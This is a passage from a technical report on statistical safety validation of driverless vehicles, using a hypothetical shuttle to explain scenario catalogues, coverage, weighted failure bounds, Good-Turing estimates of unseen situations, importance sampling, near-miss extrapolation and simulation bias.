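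Crash records are one source of scenarios. Analysts group crashes by what the vehicles were doing just before impact and turn each recurring pattern into a scenario. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* cites studies by NHTSA, the American road safety agency, as an example of finding patterns in data. But crash records show where human drivers fail. Many of those drivers fell asleep, which the shuttle can't do, and the records contain few examples of some errors it might make, such as braking hard for a shadow.

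Experts can add situations that have not yet caused a crash. Some write an ontology, which formally describes the kinds of road, road user and weather and how they can combine, and let a program generate the combinations. These can include situations missing from crash records, but only ones built from elements the experts listed.

Recorded driving shows how often each situation occurs. In *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023), a program tags the recordings with activities, such as braking or changing lanes, and with states, such as "leading vehicle". It then searches for the combination of tags that defines a scenario and counts the matches per hour of driving. If the shuttle's town recorded 100,000 trips by an ordinary bus on the same loop, the scenario counts would be a reasonable start, although pedestrians may behave differently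 in front of a driverless vehicle.

Someone then has to turn each entry into concrete tests. This is easy for a logical scenario with independent parameters, because a program can pick a value from each range. Abstract scenarios are harder. In *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes*, Putze, de Graaff and colleagues (2026) describe a 20-second scenario in which the tested car is slower than another car for the first ten seconds and at least as fast for the rest. A constraint solver finds trajectories that fit, then the test program excludes that solution and runs the solver again. If the solver keeps returning nearly identical trajectories, the tests add little, so Putze and colleagues developed measures of how varied a collection of scenarios is.

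Varied tests are useful for finding faults, but they need not reflect how often each scenario occurs in operation. For example, step-out tests may have the pedestrian appear 5 metres ahead as often as 30 metres ahead, even if pedestrians almost never step out at 5 metres on the shuttle's route.

### Combinations and coverage

Putze and colleagues point out that the number of scenario classes must be finite and manageable, while each class usually contains infinitely many concrete scenarios. The step-out scenario, for example, might have eight parameters: the shuttle's speed, the distance at which the pedestrian appears, the pedestrian's height, walking speed and clothing, the light, the rain and the slope of the road. With ten values for each, there are 10⁸ combinations. At one minute per test, running them all on one track, day and night, would take about 190 years. Adding the width of the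 parked van as a ninth parameter, also with ten values, would increase that to about 1,900 years.

Testers reduce the number of tests with combinatorial testing, which covers every combination of values for any two or three parameters rather than for all eight. Covering all pairs takes at least 100 tests, because two parameters with ten values each have 100 pairs of values. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a version in which testers divide each parameter's range into intervals, cover the combinations of intervals, and then draw exact values from them, often according to real-world probabilities.

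The saving depends on faults having simple causes. Suppose the shuttle fails only for a short pedestrian in dark clothes, at dusk, in heavy rain. A set of 150 tests covers at most 150 of the 10,000 combinations of those four parameters, so it would very probably miss the fault.

Testing at ten values also gives little evidence about the values in between unless the shuttle's behaviour changes smoothly. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reports that this smoothness does not hold in general and that a survey found no method to ensure it. Nobody can read a learned component's rule for braking, so testers who see the shuttle stop at 10 and 15 metres cannot be sure it would stop at 12.

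Coverage is the share of the catalogue, or of the combinations within it, that the tests have exercised. Software engineers have long used it to decide when to stop testing. For driving scenarios, coverage depends on how finely someone divides the parameters, and Zhao and colleagues object that this choice is arbitrary. For example, merging all speeds into "slow" and "fast" raises coverage without adding any tests.

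Coverage does not measure the probability of failure, even when it reaches 100%. Suppose the team divides the step-out scenario into 100 cells and runs one test in each, so that coverage is complete. A shuttle with a 1% chance of hitting the pedestrian in each test still has a 37% chance of passing all of them.

Betschinske and colleagues looked for ways to replace some of the real driving that a statistical safety claim requires. They found several measures of coverage, but no threshold for how much coverage is enough and no direct link between a number of scenario tests and a number of miles. One existing approach uses the average distance driven in a scenario to convert between the two, but it doesn't identify which scenarios to test.

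### Weighting the classes

Scenario tests can support a failure probability if the assessor knows how common each class is. Zhao and colleagues add up the n classes in the same way as the types of trip at the start of the report:

p = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₙθₙ

Here wᵢ is the share of class i in the operational profile, and θᵢ is the chance that the vehicle fails on a case from that class.

The formula holds only if every trip belongs to exactly one class, so a trip with both heavy rain and a step-out needs its own class or a rule for assigning it. The tests within a class must also resemble the cases that occur in service. If a program searches for the hardest step-outs, the shuttle's failure rate on them will be higher than θᵢ. Testers can correct for this only if they know how much more often each case appears in the tests than on the street.

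Suppose the manufacturer divides the shuttle's trips into three classes. Ordinary trips make up 90%. Another 9.9% involve a common conflict, such as a cyclist overtaking or a pedestrian stepping out. The last 0.1% involve something rare, such as an ambulance coming the wrong way. The shuttle completes 10,000 tests in each class without a failure.

To find the failure-free bound for all three classes together, the assessor looks for the worst shuttle that would still have a 5% chance of producing this record. The chance of no failures in any class is

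(1 − θ₁)^10,000 × (1 − θ₂)^10,000 × (1 − θ₃)^10,000

When the θs are small, this is at least 5% as long as

10,000θ₁ + 10,000θ₂ + 10,000θ₃ ≤ 3

The left side is the expected number of failures in the tests, so the worst shuttle has three expected failures to distribute among the classes. An expected failure in class i adds wᵢ/nᵢ to the failure probability, where nᵢ is the number of tests in that class. The worst case therefore puts all three in the class with the largest ratio of weight to tests. Here that is the ordinary trips, and the bound is

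3 × 0.9 / 10,000 = 0.00027

This is 270 injuries per million trips. If the shuttle had instead made 30,000 trips drawn at random from the operational profile, the bound would be 3/30,000, or 100 per million. The directed tests gave a weaker bound for the same number of tests because two-thirds of them covered only a tenth of the trips in the profile.

Adding up separate 95% bounds for the three classes would be a mistake, because each bound has its own 5% chance of being wrong. The sum would be 300 per million, but keeping the total chance of error at 5% would require 98.3% confidence in each bound, which raises the sum to about 410 per million. The joint calculation gives a lower figure because the shuttle would be unlikely to pass every test if it were at its worst in all three classes at once.

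No other division of the 30,000 tests would do better than random trips. The average of the ratios wᵢ/nᵢ, weighted by nᵢ, is always 1/30,000, so the largest ratio can't be smaller than that. The largest ratio equals 1/30,000 only if the tests are divided in proportion to the weights, with 27,000 ordinary trips, 2,970 common conflicts and 30 rare events, which is what a random sample would contain on average.

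Directed testing can give a much tighter bound if the assessor has a justified belief about where failures lie. Suppose engineers could show that the shuttle cannot injure anyone except in the rare class. The 10,000 tests in that class would then give a bound of 3 × 0.001/10,000, or 0.3 injuries per million trips. Meeting the target of one per million would take only 3,000 such tests, compared with 3 million random trips.

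That result is strong only because of the belief. If the shuttle injures somebody on two in a million ordinary trips, it misses its target but still has a 98% chance of passing the 10,000 tests in that class. The 200,000 injury-free trips with an attendant can't justify the belief either, since they are compatible with up to 15 injuries per million trips. The engineers would need another kind of evidence, such as evidence that the shuttle's low speed and soft bumper keep any contact on ordinary trips below the level that causes injury.

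The weights also need to be supported by evidence. If the figure of 0.1% comes from 100 of the 100,000 bus trips, its margin of error is about 20% of its value. The profile also changes over time, and Zhao and colleagues regard keeping the estimate up to date as an open problem for driverless vehicles.

### Removing faults

The tests so far have assessed the shuttle. Developers also test to find and repair faults. Zhao and colleagues adapted a model from software research to check whether choosing hard cases always helps with this.

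In the simplest form of the model, a vehicle has one fault, which causes a failure with probability q on a random scenario. The model optimistically assumes that if any test reveals the fault, the developers repair it completely and introduce no new one. After t random tests, the expected failure probability is

q(1 − q)^t

If the developers instead run tᵢ tests in each class, and a test in class i reveals the fault with probability dᵢ, the expected failure probability is

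q(1 − d₁)^t₁ × (1 − d₂)^t₂ × … × (1 − dₙ)^tₙ

A perception fault, such as blindness in low sun, may appear equally often in every class. Directed testing is then better only if each test is more likely than a random trip to reveal the fault. If the fault occurs in only one of n classes and the tests are divided equally among them, directed testing is better when that class makes up less than 1/n of operation. This threshold is 33% with three classes and 0.5% with 200.

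The table applies the model to two possible faults in the shuttle. The first causes an injury on 1 in 100 trips in the rare class, and the second on 1 in 10,000 ordinary trips. Both programmes use 30,000 tests.

| Fault | Injuries per million trips before testing | Expected after 30,000 random trips | Expected after 10,000 tests per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the rare class | 10 | 7.4 | Almost 0 |
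| In ordinary trips | 90 | 6 | 33 |

The directed tests almost certainly find the rare fault, while random trips have a 26% chance of finding it. For the ordinary fault, the chance is 93% with random trips and 63% with directed tests. A manufacturer that doesn't know which kind of fault its system has would be wise to use both.

Counting repaired faults can mislead about progress. According to Zhao and colleagues, E. Adams studied large IBM software systems and found that over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which causes a failure on average once in 5,000 years of operation. Repairing a hundred of them prevents one failure every 50 years, while repairing a single five-year bug prevents ten in the same time. Random testing tends to find the five-year bug first. In a vehicle, however, a rare fault that kills may matter more than a common one that causes bruises.

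### Situations that nobody listed

The weighting formula requires the classes to cover everything that can happen. ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for hazards that arise without any component breaking, treats any list of scenarios as incomplete. As Betschinske and colleagues summarise it, the standard separates known hazardous scenarios from unknown ones. Manufacturers evaluate the known ones by testing components, such as sensors, and the whole vehicle. For the unknown ones, the standard recommends exploring real traffic and running long fleet tests. Manufacturers must argue that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable and keep monitoring the vehicle after release.

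A set of test scenarios can omit ordinary situations. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and after each change it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The board named the inattention of the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor. Cars can also mishandle obvious scenarios in service, as Waymo's did with stopped school buses,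 which led to a later recall.

*On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (Poddey, Brade and colleagues, 2019) explains why testing may fail to expose such an omission. An open context is an environment, such as a public street, that has more characteristics and interactions than anyone can write down and keeps gaining new ones. Engineers must work with a simplified model of it. If they derive the tests from the same model as the design, the vehicle can pass even though the model is wrong. For example, if they assume that pedestrians use crosswalks, their test catalogue would include nobody like Herzberg. Poddey and colleagues consider such misleading support worse than missing evidence because it gives nobody a reason to look further.

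The vehicle also affects what the model must include. Metal structures beside the road may matter to a car with radar and be irrelevant to one without it, so a manufacturer can't simply reuse another's catalogue. Poddey and colleagues recommend writing down each assumption and building monitors that detect when it fails in service, ideally before anybody is hurt. These monitors can cover only the assumptions that people noticed they were making. For example, the shuttle could log every person who enters the road away from a crossing, and the manufacturer could compare the count with the share it assumed.

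### Estimating the unseen share

The risk that a scenario catalogue misses depends on how many kinds of surprise there are. Surprises may follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which many very rare types together make up a substantial share of the total. If they do, Koopman argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), a developer cannot reach acceptable safety by road testing and fixing failures as they appear.

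Suppose the shuttle meets 100 dangerous surprises per million trips. If there are ten types, each occurring ten times per million trips, a million trips will almost certainly reveal all ten, and the developers can fix them all. If there are 100,000 types, each occurring once in a billion trips, a million trips will again produce about 100 surprises, nearly all of different types. After the developers fix these, about 99,900 types remain, and the shuttle still meets about 99.9 surprises per million trips. Koopman concluded that vehicles must also be able to recognise when they are facing something unfamiliar and stay safe anyway.

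The two cases leave different traces in the record. In the first, each type appears about ten times, while in the second almost every type appears once. I. J. Good published an estimate based on this difference in 1953, building on work by Alan Turing. If f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once in n trips, the share of future trips that will be of a type not yet seen is about

f₁ / n

*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) calls this share the missing mass. The observed frequencies of the types add up to 100%, leaving nothing for types that haven't appeared yet. The Good-Turing estimate can be understood by removing one recorded trip at random and treating it as the next trip. Its type would be new only if no other recorded trip shared it, and the chance of picking such a trip is f₁/n.

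Suppose analysts find 12 types of situation that occurred only once in the 100,000 bus trips. The estimate is then 12/100,000, or 0.00012, so about 120 in every million future trips will involve a type the analysts have never seen. A count of 12 has a margin of error of more than 50%, so the true figure could easily be near 190 per million. If the shuttle injures somebody on more than one in 120 of the trips that involve an unseen type, it will miss its target even if it handles every listed situation perfectly.

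The estimate also depends on what counts as a type. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, measured the share of situations with too few examples in data from wearable motion sensors. When they divided 14 activities by the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of the movement, they got 78 types and the share rose. With finer distinctions, about 95% of the probability lay in types with fewer than five examples. They found about the same share in 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code.

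Those figures show how strongly the answer depends on the definitions. With 275 admissions spread over many diagnosis codes, most codes would have few examples anyway. Pal and colleagues also calculated the figures from observed frequencies, which give no weight to types that never appeared. For the shuttle, dividing scenarios into "ordinary", "common conflict" and "rare event" leaves no unseen types, because those three classes cover everything. Distinguishing step-outs by clothing, light and weather would produce many types seen only once. An assessor should therefore fix the definitions before counting, and make them fine enough that passing one case of a type is a good reason to expect the shuttle to pass the others.

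Developers may care more about new kinds of failure than new kinds of situation. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a rule for when to stop looking for new failures, intended for systems such as software agents. A failure counts as new if, for example, none of the fixes made so far would have prevented it. The developer can check the result after every test and stop as soon as it is good enough. An ordinary confidence bound cannot be used this way, because someone who checks it often enough will eventually see a value that is low by chance.

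The method works like a gambler betting that the chance of a new kind of failure has fallen below ε. The gambler wins a little on each test that reveals no new kind of failure and loses much of their money on each test that does. If the chance is still at least ε, the gambler can't expect to gain, however long the game lasts, so a twentyfold gain would be strong evidence that the chance is lower. Each discovery lowers the chance of further ones, so the method combines bets that start at different times. Li and colleagues tried it on records of real sessions with coding agents and obtained tighter bounds than a Good-Turing bound corrected for repeated checking.

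The method still needs many tests when failures are rare. Even if the gambler stakes everything on each test and no new failure ever appears, a twentyfold gain takes about 3/ε tests, as many as the failure-free bound requires. For a limit of one new kind of injury per million trips, that is about 3 million trips. The basic method also needs tests drawn at random from the situations the system will meet in service, although an extension allows a different distribution if the developer knows how it differs. Each kind of failure is treated as fixed once it has appeared, so any fix that doesn't work adds to the risk.

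### Tests the developer has already seen

A catalogue loses value as evidence once developers use it to improve the vehicle. Suppose the manufacturer draws 1,000 step-out scenarios at random from the profile and the shuttle fails 20, which is good evidence of a failure rate near 2%. The developers then adjust the software until it passes all 1,000. The perfect score doesn't show that the rate has fallen below the usual bound of 3/1,000, because they would have kept adjusting the software until it passed, whether they had fixed the general weakness or only its effects in those 20 cases.

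This can happen even if nobody studies the failed tests. A version that fails 0.5% of step-outs has less than a 1% chance of passing 1,000 random ones. If the team tries 100 such versions, and they fail on different cases, there is about a 49% chance that at least one passes, and the team would naturally release a version that passed.

The manufacturer can keep some tests secret, so that the developers cannot tune the shuttle to them, and run them once, on the version it intends to release. If the shuttle fails and the developers change it in response, the next version needs fresh tests. In simulation, it is easy to draw new random tests from a logical scenario, but only the concrete values are new. If the developers have tuned the shuttle to the listed classes, more draws from those classes will not show how it behaves in an unlisted one.

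### What a catalogue is useful for

Catalogues are still useful because they can include dangers that are rare but too serious to encounter for the first time in service, such as a child running out at dusk in heavy rain. Engineers can reproduce such a danger on a test track with a dummy, as often as they like, without risking anyone's life. Ničković also values scenarios because they are precise enough for a computer and still intelligible to people, so an outside reviewer can read the list and ask what is missing.

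Repeating a scenario lets engineers change one parameter at a time, which helps them find the cause of a failure, but the repetition is never perfect. Betschinske and colleagues note that complex track tests require precise control of every participant, that nobody can reproduce the weather exactly, and that a track is much simpler than a street. They conclude that no alternative they examined can fully replace driving in real traffic, and that any overall saving from scenario tests is still unproven in practice.

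Catalogues also suit regression checks, where developers rerun old tests after each update to see whether anything that used to work has stopped working. Tuning the system to the catalogue matters less here, because a new failure is a clear warning even if a pass is weak evidence. The manufacturer can run thousands of these tests in simulation overnight.

Regression checks could also reduce the amount of driving needed after an update. That amount depends heavily on how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse than the old one, and a clean rerun of a large catalogue is a reason for more confidence. The assessor has to judge how much more, because Betschinske and colleagues found no standard method for converting knowledge from earlier systems into a prior. The update may also have changed the shuttle's behaviour in situations that the catalogue doesn't contain.

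## Simulation of rare failures

Developers use simulation to find scenes in which the vehicle fails or to estimate how often it would fail in service. A program that is good at finding failures does not necessarily show how common they are.

### Searching for failures

A failure search, also known as falsification, simulates a batch of scenes, scores each by how close the vehicle came to failing, and makes the next batch resemble the worst of them. Litton, Drusinsky and Michael (2024) used such a search in *Discovering Decision Manifolds to Assure Trusted Autonomous Systems* to collect runs of a simulated driverless vehicle on both sides of the boundary between correct and incorrect behaviour. They then trained a classifier on those runs, partly so that it could monitor the vehicle in operation.

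Suppose a search tries 10,000 step-out scenes and the shuttle never hits the pedestrian. The failure-free bound of 3/10,000 doesn't apply, because the search program chose the scenes instead of drawing them at random from the operational profile. It may have concentrated on pedestrians who appear 5 to 8 metres ahead at dusk, in which case the results contain almost no evidence about a pedestrian 20 metres ahead in low sun. Finding ten collisions wouldn't establish a failure rate either, because those scenes might occur every week or once in a thousand years. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) objects for this reason to searching for any crash regardless of its likelihood, which developers need to know in order to decide what to fix first.

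Testers can keep that link by correcting each result for how they chose the scene.

### Importance sampling

As before, the failure probability p is the sum of P(x) × f(x) over all scenes, where P(x) is the probability of scene x in the operational profile. Here f(x) is simply 1 if the shuttle injures somebody in that scene and 0 if it doesn't. Now suppose the tester draws scenes from an altered distribution q(x), in which dangerous scenes are more common. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

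p = sum over all x of q(x) × [P(x) / q(x)] × f(x)

In importance sampling, the tester draws scenes from q and gives each scene x the weight P(x)/q(x). The tester then adds up the weights of the runs that ended in an injury and divides by the total number of runs. The method works only if q(x) is above zero for every scene in which the shuttle can fail.

Suppose that on the shuttle's route a pedestrian steps out less than 6 metres ahead on 1 trip in 10,000, and that 1 trip in 40 takes place at dusk in heavy rain. The tester makes each condition occur, independently, in half of the simulated trips. The weight of a trip with both is

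(0.0001 / 0.5) × (0.025 / 0.5) = 0.00001

A quarter of the simulated trips have both conditions. If the shuttle injures the pedestrian on 40% of those trips and on no others, injuries occur on 10% of all simulated trips, and the estimate averages 0.1 × 0.00001, or one injury per million trips.

Ordinary simulation, which draws scenes straight from the profile, would need far more runs to measure the same rate. Its relative standard error after n runs is about 1/√(np), so a relative standard error of ε takes

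n = 1 / (p × ε²)

runs. With p at one in a million and ε at 10%, that is 100 million runs, of which about 100 end in an injury. With importance sampling, the variance of a single run is 0.1 × 0.00001² − 0.000001², which is nine times p². Dividing 9 by 0.1² gives 900 runs. They would contain about 90 injuries, nearly as many as the 100 million ordinary runs.

O'Kelly and colleagues describe the ideal altered distribution, which would generate only failures, each in proportion to its natural frequency. Every run would then have a weight of exactly p, the probability of failure, so one run would be enough to determine it. Building that distribution requires knowing p already, so practical methods approximate it.

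### Failures that the altered distribution misses

Suppose the shuttle also overlooks people standing in front of a shiny van in low sun, and this injures somebody on 3 trips per million. The true rate is then 4 per million. If the altered distribution never produces low sun, the 900 runs will still give an estimate of about 1.0 per million with a standard error of 0.1. More runs would reduce the standard error, but the estimate would stay near 1.0 per million.

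Simulating the missing scenes very rarely is hardly better than leaving them out. Suppose 1 simulated run in 100,000 ends in a low-sun injury. Each such injury has a weight of 0.3, which is its real rate (3 in a million) divided by its simulated rate (1 in 100,000). More than 99% of the time, a set of 900 runs will contain no such injuries, and the estimate will stay near 1 per million. In the remaining cases, one such injury adds 0.3/900, or 333 per million, to the estimate. The method is unbiased because its estimates average to the true rate of 4 per million over many repetitions, but almost every individual estimate is about four times too low.

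*Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) identifies the same weakness and tries to reduce it with a generative model that turns simple random noise into simulated outcomes. The tester alters the noise instead of the outcomes, which makes failures easier to find. The method improved estimates for simulated racing cars and a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground.

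A tester can also draw a tenth of the runs from the unaltered profile, so that no weight can exceed 10. If n runs contain no failure of a certain kind, its probability is at most about 3/n under the mixed distribution and 30/n on the street. Ruling out an unnoticed kind of injury at a rate of one per million would therefore take 30 million runs, including 3 million ordinary ones, the same number that the failure-free bound requires. Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed to measure failures that testers already know how to provoke, but not the number of ordinary runs needed to rule out other kinds.

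The best check on an estimated failure probability is an independent estimate of the same probability. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, had such reference values for language-model outputs as rare as one in a billion. Vehicle researchers must get theirs from very long ordinary simulations.

### Rates from simulated traffic

O'Kelly and colleagues simulated six vehicles on a two-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California. They tested one vehicle and used neural networks, trained to imitate drivers in recorded traffic, to control the other five. About 500 random quantities determined the vehicles' starting positions, speeds and driving styles. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision (the time left before impact at current speeds) fell below a threshold.

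The team found its altered distribution with the cross-entropy method, which Litton and colleagues later adapted for their search. In each of 100 rounds, a program simulated 5,000 scenes, selected the most dangerous 1%, and shifted the distribution towards scenes like them. In the final distribution, the other vehicles boxed in the tested one, and those behind it drove 20% faster.

For the rarest event, 100,000 runs from this distribution gave an estimate of 19.8 per million with a standard error of 8.9. The same number of ordinary runs had a standard error of 14.1. But the 100 rounds had already used 500,000 runs, which brought the total to 600,000. By the formula above, that many ordinary runs would have had a standard error of about 4.5. An altered distribution is more worthwhile when the failures are rarer, or when developers can reuse it on other versions of the vehicle.

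O'Kelly and colleagues published eight comparisons of importance sampling with ordinary simulation, four for a vehicle that relied mainly on lidar and four for one that also used rendered camera images. Importance sampling gave the lower estimate in seven of them. In the clearest case, it estimated 1,080 per million (standard error 95), while ordinary simulation estimated 1,330 (standard error 32). The comparisons overlap, so this pattern may be chance, but it would also occur if the altered distribution seldom produced some of the dangerous scenes. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) later applied adaptive importance sampling to OpenPilot, a commercial driving system from Comma AI.

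Longer drives are harder to handle because every surrounding driver makes a decision at every moment, and the trip's weight is the product of the ratios for all those decisions. If a simulated driver would naturally cut in at one moment in 10,000 and the tester raises that to one in ten, each cut-in divides the trip's weight by 1,000. After hundreds of altered decisions, the weights would vary so widely that a few runs would determine the whole estimate. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* therefore alters only one vehicle at a time, and only at moments when a crash is possible, so that every other decision contributes a ratio of 1.

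Five years after O'Kelly's experiment, Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to choose those moments and manoeuvres. Ordinary training failed because crashes are so rare that nearly all the data came from moments when nothing dangerous could happen. In a preliminary experiment, they removed those moments, which made up 99.3% of all time steps, and training succeeded. On a simulated 400-metre stretch of two-lane highway, their method needed an average of 91,000 tests to reach a set precision, about 2,100 times fewer than the 190 million that ordinary simulation needed.

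Crashes were about 20,000 times more frequent in the altered traffic than in ordinary traffic. The saving would also have been about 20,000-fold if all crashes had had equal weights, so the unequal weights reduced the saving by roughly a factor of ten. Feng and colleagues also tried a more obvious way of training the network, using traffic that the network itself controlled. The crash rate rose steadily during training, which looked like progress, but the resulting estimate was too low.

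The reference value for these comparisons came from 234 million ordinary simulated tests, which at the measured rate would contain only about 37 crashes, so agreement with it can't rule out an error of up to about a third. "Unbiased" in the paper means only that the estimates have the same average as those from the team's simulated ordinary traffic. It doesn't show that the simulated traffic resembles traffic on real roads.

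Researchers have since worked on making the simulated traffic more realistic. In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) trained a network on recorded vehicle movements at a busy roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The network reproduced ordinary driving well, but its simulated vehicles crashed too often because the recordings contained very few dangerous moments. Yan and colleagues added a component that steers vehicles out of all but a set proportion of conflicts, and adjusted that proportion until the crashes matched real statistics.

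*Behavioral Safety Assessment, Part I* uses a similar adjustment. Simulated drivers sometimes overlook a nearby vehicle for a while, and the team tunes how often this happens to match real crash data. In Part II (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues report that simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, against 3.00 for real drivers in Michigan. This close agreement is weak evidence of realism because the team had already tuned the simulation to crash statistics. The comparison also covers only human drivers among other human drivers.

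Liu and colleagues then tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, in about 3,500 simulated laps of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. They estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Ordinary simulation could measure a rate of one crash every 330 miles with 10% precision in about 33,000 miles, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work on a vehicle as safe as a human driver. The laps were useful for finding faults. In one small roundabout, Autoware got stuck after replanning its path around an encroaching car, but only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position. Its developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it.

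The team gave Autoware the exact positions of all surrounding objects, so the estimate leaves out every crash that begins with a missed or misread object. In 2018, O'Kelly and colleagues gave one of their vehicles rendered camera images, which made the simulations run about 15 times slower. Liu and colleagues say their method could be extended with newer software for generating sensor data, including NVIDIA's Omniverse and Cosmos.

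The surrogate that selects dangerous moments can also miss some of them. *Part I* estimates the chance of a crash from the behaviour of human drivers, because the testers don't know how the vehicle will react. But a shuttle that brakes hard for shadows will fail at moments when a human driver would be in no danger. The surrounding traffic behaves naturally at those moments, so the method doesn't make these failures more frequent, and a few thousand laps may contain none.

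### From near-misses to crashes

Engineers can also count near-misses and extrapolate, instead of making crashes more frequent. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values. One of its main theorems is that, for a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. Engineers can estimate this distribution's scale σ and shape ξ from the near-misses.

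Suppose a near-miss is a trip on which the gap between the shuttle and another person falls below 1 metre, and that this happened on 200 of the 200,000 trips with an attendant. A collision is a gap that has fallen short by the full metre. If σ is in metres, the chance of a collision per trip is

0.001 × (1 + ξ/σ)^(−1/ξ)

When ξ is zero, this becomes 0.001 × e^(−1/σ). If σ is 0.15 metres, the estimate is 1.3 collisions per million trips, although the record it is based on contains no collisions.

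However, the predicted rate depends heavily on the shape parameter, ξ. With σ unchanged, a ξ of 0.1 gives 6.0 collisions per million, and a ξ of −0.1 gives 0.017. At −0.15, the longest possible shortfall is 1 metre and the predicted rate is zero. With 200 near-misses, the 95% margin of error for ξ is about 0.14, which is too wide to separate these values reliably. Counting every gap below 2 metres would supply more data, but the theorem applies only far out in the tail, and gaps of that size may be part of normal driving.

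The extrapolation also assumes that collisions are more extreme versions of near-misses, which is hard to check in an opaque system. That may be true of a shuttle that detects everyone and sometimes brakes a little late. But if a shuttle's worst collisions happen because it doesn't detect somebody, they have a different cause, and the gaps on trips where it braked correctly can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

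*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) also addresses the scarcity of crashes. It puts the probability of a crash at any given moment between one in a billion and one in a million, so low that even very large datasets give noisy estimates. It proposes supplementing the data with counterfactual versions of near-misses, in which events turn out differently. This reduces the statistical noise, but the estimates then depend on whether the counterfactuals are realistic.

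Simulated drivers often behave unrealistically in crashes, according to *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026). It criticises existing methods for producing crashes in which drivers stay aggressive throughout, do not respond to the emergency, or move in physically implausible ways. Its own simulator uses records of real crashes as a guide. Unrealistic traffic can make the estimated failure rate too high or too low. Drivers who never brake in an emergency make the tested vehicle look too dangerous, while Yan and colleagues show that a simulator with the wrong distances between vehicles can make it look too safe.

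### Sampling error and simulation bias

Simulation bias is the difference between the system's true failure probability in the simulator and in the world. Zhao and colleagues, in their paper on scenario-based testing, separate it from the errors caused by running a limited number of tests. If θ is a true failure probability and θ̂ an estimate of it, with s for the simulator and r for the road, then

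θ̂s − θ̂r = (θ̂s − θs) + (θs − θr) + (θr − θ̂r)

The first and last terms are sampling errors, which shrink as testers collect more simulated and real data. The middle term is the simulation bias, and only a better simulator can reduce it. The estimate from the 900 runs in the earlier example had a standard error of 10%, but that figure covers only the first term.

Zhao and colleagues propose a test of how well simulator and road estimates of risk agree, which they call risk estimation fidelity. A simulator passes if, with at least a chosen level of confidence, its estimate differs from the road estimate by less than a set tolerance. In their invented example, a vehicle has 17 near-misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated scenarios (2.25%). The tolerance is 2 percentage points and the required confidence is 95%.

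The estimates differ by 1.15 points. Their standard errors are 0.81 points for the road and 0.33 for the simulator, which combine to 0.88. Treating the difference as normally distributed, Zhao and colleagues calculate an 83% probability that it lies within the tolerance, so the simulator fails. They then imagine doubling the simulated scenarios to 4,000, with 102 near-misses, which raises the probability to 91%. Finally, they imagine an improved simulator that produces 58 near-misses in 2,000 scenarios. It passes at just over 95%, but would fail with 57 near-misses.

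The original difference is only 1.3 standard errors, so it could have arisen without any simulation bias. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 500 road scenarios, and more simulation cannot remove it. In the last step of the example, the improved simulator runs 50,000 scenarios and gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.69% to 2.98% for the rate in simulation. The road data alone are compatible with rates from about 1.8% to 5.0%.

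The test has almost no power when failures are rare. If the shuttle injures somebody on one trip in a million, 500 road trips have a 99.95% chance of containing no injury. A simulator that never produces an injury would match that record perfectly. The tolerance of 2 percentage points is also 20,000 times the shuttle's target injury rate, and checking a tolerance small enough to matter would take millions of road trips.

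A simulator that matches the real rate of near-misses can still get the injury rate wrong, because frequent and rare events can depend on different parts of the simulator. Near-misses may depend mostly on braking distances and walking speeds, which engineers can measure. Injuries may depend on glare, unusual clothing or a sensor fault that nobody modelled. Suppose the simulator gets the near-misses right but gives 0.5 injuries per million trips when the true rate is 5. At the true rate, the expected number of injuries in the 200,000 trips with an attendant is one, and there is a 37% chance of none. Zhao and colleagues also point out that two estimates can agree even if the simulated and real failures are quite different.

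They treat a failed comparison as good evidence that either the simulator is inaccurate or the road sample is unrepresentative. A pass needs support from other evidence, such as the accuracy of the physical models and the quality of the simulator's development. They would also like the test to distinguish simulated failures that never happen on the road, which may be tolerable, from real hazards missing from the simulator, which can be catastrophic.

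### Tests on real vehicles

Researchers can look for simulation bias by repeating tests with a real vehicle. Feng and colleagues drove a Lincoln equipped with Autoware on a 4-kilometre highway track and on the streets of Mcity. The other cars existed only in a simulator, which tracked the Lincoln and made them respond to its movements. Liu and colleagues used a similar set-up for several laps of Mcity and saw a variety of crashes, which they describe as consistent with their simulation. In one, a virtual car ran a red light, and the Lincoln slowed down but still hit it.

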